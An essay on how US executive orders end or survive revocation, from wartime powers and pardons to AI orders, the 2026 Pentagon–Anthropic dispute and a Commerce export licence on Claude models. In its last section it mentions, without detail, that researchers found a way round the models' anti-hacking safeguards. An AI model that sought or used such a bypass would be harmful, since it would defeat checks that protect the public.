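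Four months later the Court considered how far this went. Kurt Ludecke was a former Nazi who had fallen out with the party, escaped from a German concentration camp and published a book in the United States called *I Knew Hitler*. The authorities arrested him the day after Pearl Harbor. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the Attorney General ordered his removal under the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which gives the President power over enemy nationals when there is a "declared war". Another 530 people were awaiting the outcome of his case.

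The Supreme Court ruled against Ludecke by five votes to four in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that war "does not cease with a cease-fire order". The government could end a war by treaty, legislation or proclamation, but he called this "a political act" and said judges were not competent to second-guess the President about it. He left open whether a court could ever find that a war had ended when the government said otherwise. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, called the continuing war with Germany "a pure fiction". He pointed out that after the First World War the Attorney General had told Congress that no law allowed such deportations once the fighting was over. Congress had then passed a law that allowed them and guaranteed a hearing. Douglas, who had written the opinion in the Cleveland case, joined the dissent. The United States did not formally end its state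 of war with Germany until October 1951.

Holmes's willingness to check the facts is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's refusal. The statutes partly explain the difference, since the rent law depended on an actual housing shortage and the 1798 act on a legal state of war. Judges are also more comfortable deciding whether housing is scarce than whether the country is at peace. All of these cases concerned powers that Congress had granted or used itself, so a President relying only on his own authority might get less deference.

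The Court had already used a formal test for the end of the Civil War. In *The Protector* (1872), to decide whether an appeal was timely, it held that the war ended when President Johnson proclaimed it over, on 2 April 1866 for most of the South and 20 August 1866 for Texas. By those dates, the war power lasted about a year after Lee's surrender and was still available when the Thirteenth Amendment took effect in December 1865. General Granger's order at Galveston in June 1865 was therefore still a wartime order, at least formally. The army's duty to maintain the freed people's freedom would not have expired before December either, though nobody in 1865 could have known which dates the Court would choose.

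### Emergencies that Presidents renew every year

Before 1976 a President could declare a national emergency with no end date, and Presidents rarely ended one. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four were still in effect, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those emergencies and set rules for new declarations. The President must now name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, he publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress.

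Congress tried to make national emergencies expire by default, but Presidents can renew them with almost no effort. The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. President Carter declared it to freeze the Iranian government's assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every President since has renewed the emergency.

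The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the President's consent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way, because the Constitution requires it to send legislation to the President. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and ending an emergency over the President's objection now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In March 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two-thirds. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency the following month.

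In principle, someone whose property the government froze under a very old emergency could rely on Holmes to argue that the facts had changed. Judges have been reluctant to hear this argument in foreign affairs cases, for much the same reasons Frankfurter gave. In practice, an order based on a declared emergency usually lasts as long as successive Presidents want it to.

### Why a President cannot bind the next one

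The Constitution gives the executive power to "a President", and each holder of the office has all of it. A President cannot stop his successors from revoking an order, because he has no more authority than they will have. If he declared the order permanent, the next President could revoke that declaration along with the rest.

Legislatures are in the same position. In 1795 Georgia sold a huge area of western land after the buyers had bribed members of its legislature. The next legislature cancelled the sale, but by then the buyers had resold some of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) Chief Justice Marshall agreed that one legislature could repeal an earlier one's general laws. But he held that it could not take back land that people had already acquired under such a law, since "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power". Similarly, revoking a presidential order stops it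 from applying in future but doesn't by itself reverse what officials have already done.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* observes that an outgoing President may issue orders to secure a legacy, especially if he expects his successor to want a different policy. Orders are a weak way to do this because the successor can revoke them. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day back in office was a normal use of that power.

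Anyone other than the President has a much harder time ending an order. In 2001 President George W. Bush signed order 13233, which made it easier for former Presidents, and people they had designated, to keep White House records secret. *Reversing Executive Action*, in the *California Law Review*, describes the attempts to undo it. The House of Representatives voted 333 to 93 to repeal the order, but a single senator reportedly placed a hold on the bill and it never became law. The American Historical Association and others sued for access to thousands of Reagan's documents. President Obama revoked the order on his first full day in office.

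Until it is revoked, an order or regulation can bind even the administration that issued it. During the Watergate scandal, the Attorney General issued a regulation giving the special prosecutor independence, including the right to contest the President's claims of privilege. President Nixon argued in 1974 that his dispute with the prosecutor over the White House tapes was an internal matter for the executive branch. The Supreme Court replied that the Attorney General could have changed the regulation but had not, and that "so long as this regulation is extant it has the force of law". The need to revoke a rule openly constrains an administration when doing so would cause a scandal.

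### Undoing what agencies have done

The President can revoke an order without asking for comments or giving reasons, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies to agencies and the Supreme Court has held that he isn't one. His departments are agencies, so they normally have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain their decision before they make or repeal a binding rule. If a department writes a rule under a statute on a President's orders and his successor revokes the order, the rule stays in force until the department repeals it through the same process.

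A department may need to justify ending a policy even if it made that policy informally. In 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memorandum creating Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let people who had come to the United States as children without legal status apply for two years' protection from deportation. Those who received it could then get permission to work. DACA was neither a formal rule nor an executive order. In September 2017 the Acting Secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, which then covered about 700,000 people, because the Attorney General had advised her that it was illegal.

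In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Duke had not ended DACA properly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that everyone agreed the department could end DACA but disagreed about how it had done so. The Attorney General had objected mainly to the programme's benefits, such as work permits. Duke had not considered ending the benefits while keeping the protection from deportation, or weighed how much people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in courses, started businesses or had children. The department gave fuller reasons in 2018, but Roberts would not count them because an agency has to defend a decision on the grounds it gave when it made it.

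Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought DACA had been unlawful from the start, partly because the department had created it without asking for public comment. He thought a new administration should not need elaborate reasons to stop breaking the law. He had a point about incentives: if one administration can create a programme by memorandum but later ones have to defend every detail of ending it, administrations will be tempted to act quickly and carelessly. But Roberts wasn't asking for much, since the department could have written a better memorandum and tried again.

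The Trump administration ran out of time to end DACA after the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Regents* in June 2020. Biden took office seven months later, and in 2022 the Department of Homeland Security reissued DACA as a formal rule. The ruling did not make the programme permanent, but it kept the administration from ending it before the 2020 election.

### Acts that are already complete

*Marbury v. Madison* (1803) is famous for establishing that courts can strike down acts of Congress, but Chief Justice John Marshall first had to decide when a presidential appointment was complete. In the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia. Adams signed the commission, and Marshall, who was then Secretary of State, sealed it but failed to get it delivered before Thomas Jefferson took office. Jefferson told his officials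 to withhold it.

Marshall held that Marbury's appointment was complete once Adams had signed the commission and Marshall's department had sealed it, and that the law did not require delivery. Since the job had a fixed term of five years and the President could not dismiss its holder at will, Jefferson had no power to revoke the appointment. But Marshall also held that the Court could not order the delivery, because the law giving it jurisdiction to do so was unconstitutional, and Marbury never got the office he had a right to. A completed act can therefore have no effect, even if a successor has no power to revoke it, when he refuses to honour it and no court will make him.

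For pardons, Marshall put the moment of completion later. He wrote in *United States v. Wilson* (1833) that a pardon is "a deed, to the validity of which delivery is essential". That rule decided *In re De Puy* (1869). Just before leaving office, President Johnson signed a pardon for a prisoner named Moses De Puy, and the government sent it to a federal marshal. President Grant recalled it within days of taking over, before the marshal had passed it on. Grant could not have recalled the pardon after delivery, but the court in New York held that it was still undelivered because the marshal was the President's own officer.

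Marshall held that a commission was complete without delivery but a pardon was not, because he thought of a pardon as a private gift, which a person might refuse. Holmes rejected that idea in *Biddle v. Perovich* (1927), holding that a President could reduce a death sentence to life imprisonment without the prisoner's consent, because a pardon was no longer "a private act of grace". Administrations still rely on the delivery rule. In December 2008 Bush pardoned Isaac Toussie, a New York property developer convicted of fraud, and withdrew the pardon the next day after reports that Toussie's father had given money to the Republicans. The White House's position was that he could withdraw it because it had not yet been delivered.

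A general amnesty takes effect without being delivered to each person it covers. At Christmas 1868, Johnson pardoned everyone who had taken part in the rebellion, and three years later the Supreme Court held that judges had to take notice of his proclamation as a public act. This is probably the closest parallel to Lincoln's claim that nobody could retract the Emancipation Proclamation, since both Presidents announced a change in the legal position of a whole class of people. But an amnesty gives up the government's own right to punish, while Lincoln was extinguishing the claims of private owners, and a President's power to do that is much more contestable.

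National monuments are harder to classify than any of these. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets the President proclaim a monument on federal land to protect historic or scientific sites. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish the monument at Castle Pinckney, a disused fort in the harbour at Charleston, South Carolina, but Attorney General Homer Cummings advised him that he couldn't. Congress had given Presidents the power to create monuments and had not mentioned abolishing them. Cummings thought that a President using such a power was acting for Congress, so only Congress could undo the result. Congress abolished the monument in 1956.

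The Justice Department withdrew this advice in May 2025. In a new opinion, written while the administration was considering what to do about two monuments Biden had created in California, it argued that the power to declare that a site deserves protection includes the power to decide that it does not, or never did. Presidents had already been shrinking monuments for a century. Woodrow Wilson cut the Mount Olympus monument in Washington State roughly in half in 1915. Trump cut Bears Ears in Utah by about 85 percent in 2017, and Biden restored it in 2021.

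The 2025 opinion fits the way monuments work, because a monument looks like a continuing rule that depends on officials refusing permits for mining and drilling. But Cummings's argument was about who had the authority, and it did not depend on a monument being a completed act. In other land laws of the era, such as a 1910 law on temporary reservations, Congress stated that the President could revoke what he had done, but it did not do so in the Antiquities Act. If Cummings was right, a later President may be unable to revoke a continuing rule when Congress delegated only the power to make it. The 2025 opinion guides the government's own lawyers but would not bind a court.

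### How many orders survive

The political scientist Sharece Thrower was one of the first to study systematically how long executive orders last. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Thrower used survival analysis to examine the orders that Presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live. Here it estimates the chance that a President will revoke an order in each year it is in force, based on conditions that are fixed when the order is signed, such as whether the President's party controls Congress, and others that change from year to year, such as the views of the current President.

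Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* reports Thrower's finding that orders were more likely to survive if they had strong statutory authority, if the current President agreed politically with the one who issued them, and if they were issued under divided government, when the other party held at least part of Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes the last result to quality and consensus, since a President who expects opposition has a reason to write an order that more people can accept.

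The evidence for this is not very solid. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated the study with corrected records and extended it to January 2021. They found that 65 orders in the original data had the wrong revoking President. More importantly, the estimated effects of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other variables the model included. The most robust result was that Presidents revoke the orders of Presidents they disagree with, as people would expect. They also point out that a single order President Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data. It cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive".

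Lowande and Poznansky examined nearly 6,500 orders and found that 74 percent were never revoked. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that extends Thrower's work, gives a higher revocation rate of 31 percent for orders issued between 1949 and 2013. It also reports that Presidents amended 21 percent of those orders and superseded 9 percent. In all, Presidents altered half of the orders in some way.

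Partisanship affects revocation less than news coverage of a new President's first week suggests. Lowande and Poznansky estimate that an order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and that this rises by about 4.5 points if the other party wins. Presidents of the issuer's party made most revocations, and the President who signed the order made 29 percent. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reports political scientist James Pfiffner's similar finding that the yearly number of reversals did not differ much after a change of party. These figures count housekeeping orders and major ones equally, so they are of limited use for predicting whether a controversial policy will survive.

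Lowande and Poznansky added a distinction between orders whose results are hard to undo and the rest. They counted an order as hard to undo if the President used it to release, move or set aside government property or staff, for example by selling land or declassifying documents. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others. They argue that this is because revoking an order achieves little once the land has been sold. Hard-to-undo orders made up a majority of the total until the early 1950s but only about a fifth since Reagan's time, so modern Presidents mostly issue orders that their successors can easily reverse.

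Foster looks at how a policy can also survive by creating people who will defend it. Since Reagan, Democratic Presidents have cancelled a ban on aid to foreign groups that provide or promote abortion, and Republican Presidents have restored it. Under Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors to leave state-licensed cannabis businesses alone. Trump's first Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, withdrew those instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no sign that prosecutions had resumed. The policy survived in practice because the industry was by then too large and too well connected to prosecute.

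### Three orders and how they ended

In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of black railway porters, threatened to bring 100,000 people to Washington to protest against discrimination in defence jobs. On 25 June, a week before the march, President Roosevelt signed order 8802, which banned discrimination in defence industries and the federal government because of race, creed, colour or national origin. He also created a Committee on Fair Employment Practice to hear complaints, and Randolph called off the march. The committee could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not punish anyone. The share of defence workers who were black rose from about 3 percent in 1942 to about 8 percent by the end of the war, although the labour shortage would have raised it somewhat anyway.

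Congress closed the committee by cutting off its funding, without any President revoking the order. In 1944 it barred agencies that a President had created by executive order from spending money for more than a year unless Congress had specifically funded them. In 1945 it gave the committee $250,000 to close down, and the committee shut in 1946. Truman wanted a permanent committee, but Southern senators blocked the bill with a filibuster. New York passed its own fair employment law in 1945, and other states followed. Later Presidents issued orders covering federal contractors, but federal law did not generally ban job discrimination by private employers until the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

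Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, authorizing the army to exclude anyone it chose from areas it designated. Congress supported the order a month later by making it a crime to disobey the army's restrictions. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. The army announced the end of the mass exclusion in December 1944, the day before the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not detain a citizen it conceded was loyal. The last camp closed in 1946.

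Nobody revoked the order at the time, and many Japanese Americans worried that a future President might use it again. On 19 February 1976, the order's 34th anniversary, President Ford issued a proclamation to remove the doubt. He declared that all authority under the order had already ended when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946. The Court's reasoning in Ludecke makes that less certain, because the state of war formally continued after 1946. Later in 1976, in the National Emergencies Act, Congress repealed the criminal law that had backed the order. The people who had lost homes, farms and businesses recovered little until 1988, when Congress apologized and provided $20,000 for each survivor.

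Executive Order 11246 lasted much longer as a working rule. President Lyndon Johnson signed it in September 1965, a year after the Civil Rights Act. It went further than the Act by requiring federal contractors to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps to ensure they recruited and treated people without discrimination. The Labor Department could cancel the contracts of firms that did not comply. The order eventually covered companies employing about a fifth of American workers. Johnson added sex discrimination in 1967, and Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014.

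The order nearly ended in the mid-1980s, when Reagan's Attorney General, Edwin Meese, wanted to rewrite it. The Labor Secretary objected, as did some large employers, who had built their hiring systems around it and did not want to start again. Reagan left it alone. This is roughly the kind of support Foster describes, and it lasted almost 60 years. But Congress never wrote the order's requirements into a statute, so the order always depended on the sitting President.

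On 21 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, allowing contractors to keep following the old rules for 90 days. Within days the Labor Department told its staff to stop enforcing them. The department's regulations under the order were still on the books, and in July it proposed to repeal them through the usual public process. That process did not protect the regulations in practice, because they rested on the order and not on a statute. Contractors still had to take affirmative action for disabled workers and for veterans, because Congress had required it in laws of 1973 and 1974.

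## US executive orders on frontier AI and what survived revocation

President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, had been in force for 448 days when President Trump revoked it, the day before he revoked Executive Order 11246. Some of what officials had set up under the AI order stopped at once, and some is still running under another name. What happened to each part depended largely on the legal power behind it, and Presidents have few such powers over AI companies.

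### Where a President could find the power

Congress has not given the President general authority over companies that develop frontier AI. A President who wants to bind them has to rely on a power that Congress granted for another purpose, the government's position as a customer, or the Constitution alone.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the President make companies fill government orders before anyone else's, but it also lets him demand information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on. Wilfully refusing is a crime. Biden used the information power in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to require reports from AI developers. This power let the government learn about a model but not delay or forbid its release. The power is also temporary, because Congress renews most of the Act for only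 a few years at a time. When Biden signed the order, the power was due to expire on 30 September 2025, so even if his successor had wanted the reports, they would have depended on Congress renewing the Act.

Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to freeze Iranian assets. Once a President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Act lets him block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not let him impose tariffs. It lets him "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs, and the majority would not read so large a power into a general verb.

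The decision did not affect the President's power to block foreign transactions, which the statute spells out. But a President who tried to license AI models under IEEPA would have to find that power in the text, which would be even harder if both the developer and its customers were American. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that term arguably covers an AI model and its answers.

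The government can also decide what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies not to use AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An order like this binds officials directly, but it binds companies only if they want to sell to the government. A developer that rejects the terms can still sell to everyone else.

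The last possible legal basis is the President's authority as commander in chief, which Lincoln used for the Proclamation. It covers which AI tools the armed forces use, but it looks like a weak basis for giving orders to a private laboratory, because Truman made much the same claim over the steel mills and lost. Neither Biden's 2023 order nor Trump's June 2026 order mentions it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

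The government came close to testing several of these powers in early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

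Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to take the software anyway. In a statement two days later, summarized by TechInformed, Amodei said the department had also threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems. The first two threats are hard to reconcile, since a supply-chain designation treats a product as too risky for defence work, while the Act is for products the military needs.

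LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that what the Act allowed depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. Priority access to the model Anthropic already sold would be close to the Act's normal use. A version without the safeguards is arguably a different product, and the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. No court had to decide, because the administration apparently dropped the threat by Friday. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the administration instead chose a formal supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and thought the designation went beyond what the statute authorized.

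Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough reason to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk of the kind the law covers. The ruling also restricts defence contractors, but only in their work for the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

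The government now has an appeals court ruling supporting its power to exclude an AI company from defence work, but no ruling that it can make a company change its model. The dispute was also about removing a developer's safeguards. The powers that could support a safety rule can also support an order to drop one, depending on who is President.

### What order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned federal agencies tasks with deadlines, but two parts would have imposed duties on private companies.

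The first used the Defense Production Act. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

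Since nobody could say in advance which models were dangerous, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department defined better criteria. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological data. It also covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough connections between their machines. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold for models in about twelve days. By most outside estimates, no company released a model above 10²⁶ operations while the order was in force, but companies also had to report plans to train one.

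For the other part, Biden used IEEPA, relying on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer using their computers to train a large model. The rules would also have required the companies to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities.

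The table lists the main parts of the order, and some things officials did alongside it, with the fate of each.

| Part | Legal vehicle | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report on models above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters | Defense Production Act | The duty ended with the order |
| Commerce rule to make those reports quarterly (September 2024) | Proposed regulation under the same Act | Commerce had not finished it, so it never took effect |
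| Cloud companies report foreign customers training large models (January 2024) | Proposed regulation under IEEPA | Commerce had not finished it, so it never took effect |
| Guidance on generative AI and secure software from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publications that bind nobody | Still available |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce's own decision, without a statute | Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and changed its mission |
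| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | Voluntary agreements with the institute | Testing continued under CAISI |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Memorandums from the White House budget office, which statutes also called for | The budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Condition of federal research grants | Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
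| AI Safety and Security Board | Advisory committee of the Department of Homeland Security | The department dismissed the members of its advisory committees in January 2025 |

### Why some parts survived

The reporting duty was the strongest part of the order and the first to end. By the end of January 2024, the White House said that Commerce had used the Act to make developers report. But Congress had only allowed the President to require reports, not obliged him to, so companies no longer had to report once the new President stopped requiring it. Revocation could not undo the reports they had already sent.

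In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have given the reporting duty a stronger legal basis. If Commerce had finished the rule, the next administration would have had to go through public notice and comment to repeal it, as the Department of Homeland Security would now have to do with DACA. But Commerce had left itself only about four months before the inauguration to complete the same slow procedure, and a proposed rule has no legal effect.

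Finishing it might not have helped for long. Days before Biden left office, Commerce issued a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights under export law and did not depend on order 14110. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it. The distinction made little difference to a company deciding whether to comply, but a later administration could start enforcing a rule that was still on the books, whereas it would have to write a new one if Commerce had repealed it.

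The cloud proposal also drew on an earlier order from Trump himself. He had first ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Revoking Biden's order left that one in place, so part of the cloud policy still rested on a presidential order, although Commerce had never finished the rule.

Biden's order did not include the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it two days later and placed it inside NIST, which the order had assigned much of its testing work. Congress had not created the institute by statute, so the new administration could have closed it without congressional approval. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the renaming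 as part of a wider shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

CAISI kept testing models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of working with it to find weaknesses in their systems. On 5 May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let the government evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

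The agreements probably survived because they were useful to both sides. The companies got free testing from people with access to classified information, and the government got an early look at the models. Order 11246 survived under Reagan for a similar reason, since large employers had come to depend on it. But either side can end the agreements, and nobody outside can make them continue.

The guidance to agencies was the only case in which Congress had already legislated. Laws from 2020 and 2022 directed the White House budget office to advise agencies on AI, and that duty remained after Trump revoked Biden's order. His administration could decide what the guidance contained, but it still had to issue some. In April 2025, the budget office replaced the Biden memorandums with new ones, which still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to test "high-impact" systems before using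 them.

Some of the work done under Biden's order survived its revocation. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies left the NIST guidance on generative AI in place, perhaps because it is not binding and some companies were using it.

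### The order of June 2026

For over a year the Trump administration had no formal process for checking frontier models before release. In May 2026 it planned to create one by executive order and invited AI executives to an Oval Office signing ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe how a few last-minute calls stopped the order, even though the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority. According to the itbb newsletter's *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump between the Wednesday evening invitations and Thursday morning. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model.

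Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. The review period was now up to 30 days. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is order 14409, sets out a process in four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and use them to set a threshold.
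2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

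The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. The window is therefore earlier than most summaries suggest.

Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in that developers can ignore it. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order is also narrower, because the June threshold considers only hacking, while Biden's definition of a dangerous model also covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control. But a company that takes part gives the government the model itself, whereas Biden's order mostly required reports.

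Liu calls this the first federal review framework for frontier models. That is right if "framework" means a process set out in a presidential order, but the AI Safety Institute had been getting access to unreleased models by agreement since 2024. The bigger change is in who runs the process. The order chooses an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial products, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted, and gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

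Trump did bind his own officials. The order gave the cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue directives protecting civilian government networks, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. All of these are continuing rules. The order ends with the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither developers nor the public could sue if officials failed to follow it.

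### The framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. A White House official told Axios that they had finished on time, but the White House would not publish the framework or name those who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

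Outsiders know about the arrangement from people who were briefed on it. On 4 August the White House held a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's report on the meeting (2026) also lists Microsoft and several smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing in principle does not mean that a company has submitted a model, and the White House has not provided a list of developers that have done so.

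Nolan's sources said the framework covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so the framework seems to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These apparently include the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies that worry Washington most, though a voluntary US scheme would hardly have reached them anyway. The omission matters more for American companies that release open weights, some of which fear that customers will prefer models with apparent government approval.

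While the government reviews a model, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. If this is accurate, it would be one of the few measures that address how companies use their most capable models internally before release. But it would apply only to companies that volunteer, and only for 30 days.

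Critics with very different views disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, said the rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The secrecy also makes the framework easier to abandon. Officials could change it or stop applying it, and few people outside the participating companies would notice. Nixon could not quietly drop the special prosecutor regulation, because it was public.

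### An export licence by letter

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic alone. A letter from Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

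The letter and the June order do not formally conflict. Section 3(c) provides only that section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing. It does not forbid licensing under other laws, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Commerce can privately notify a company that it needs a licence, without public comment.

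It is doubtful that those laws cover a chatbot. Export law treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone using Fable only gets answers to questions and never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce had classed as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions from 2009 to 2014 that took the same position. It also cites a pending bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think Commerce lacks that power now.

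The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the export rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing its source code. This seems a fair point against the letter, but a weaker one about the risk, because distilling a model may be a good deal easier than reverse engineering a large program.

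An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune's report on the models' return (2026) said Lutnick described the government as having spent that time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, Commerce's claim to this power will remain untested, and the department could use it against another company.

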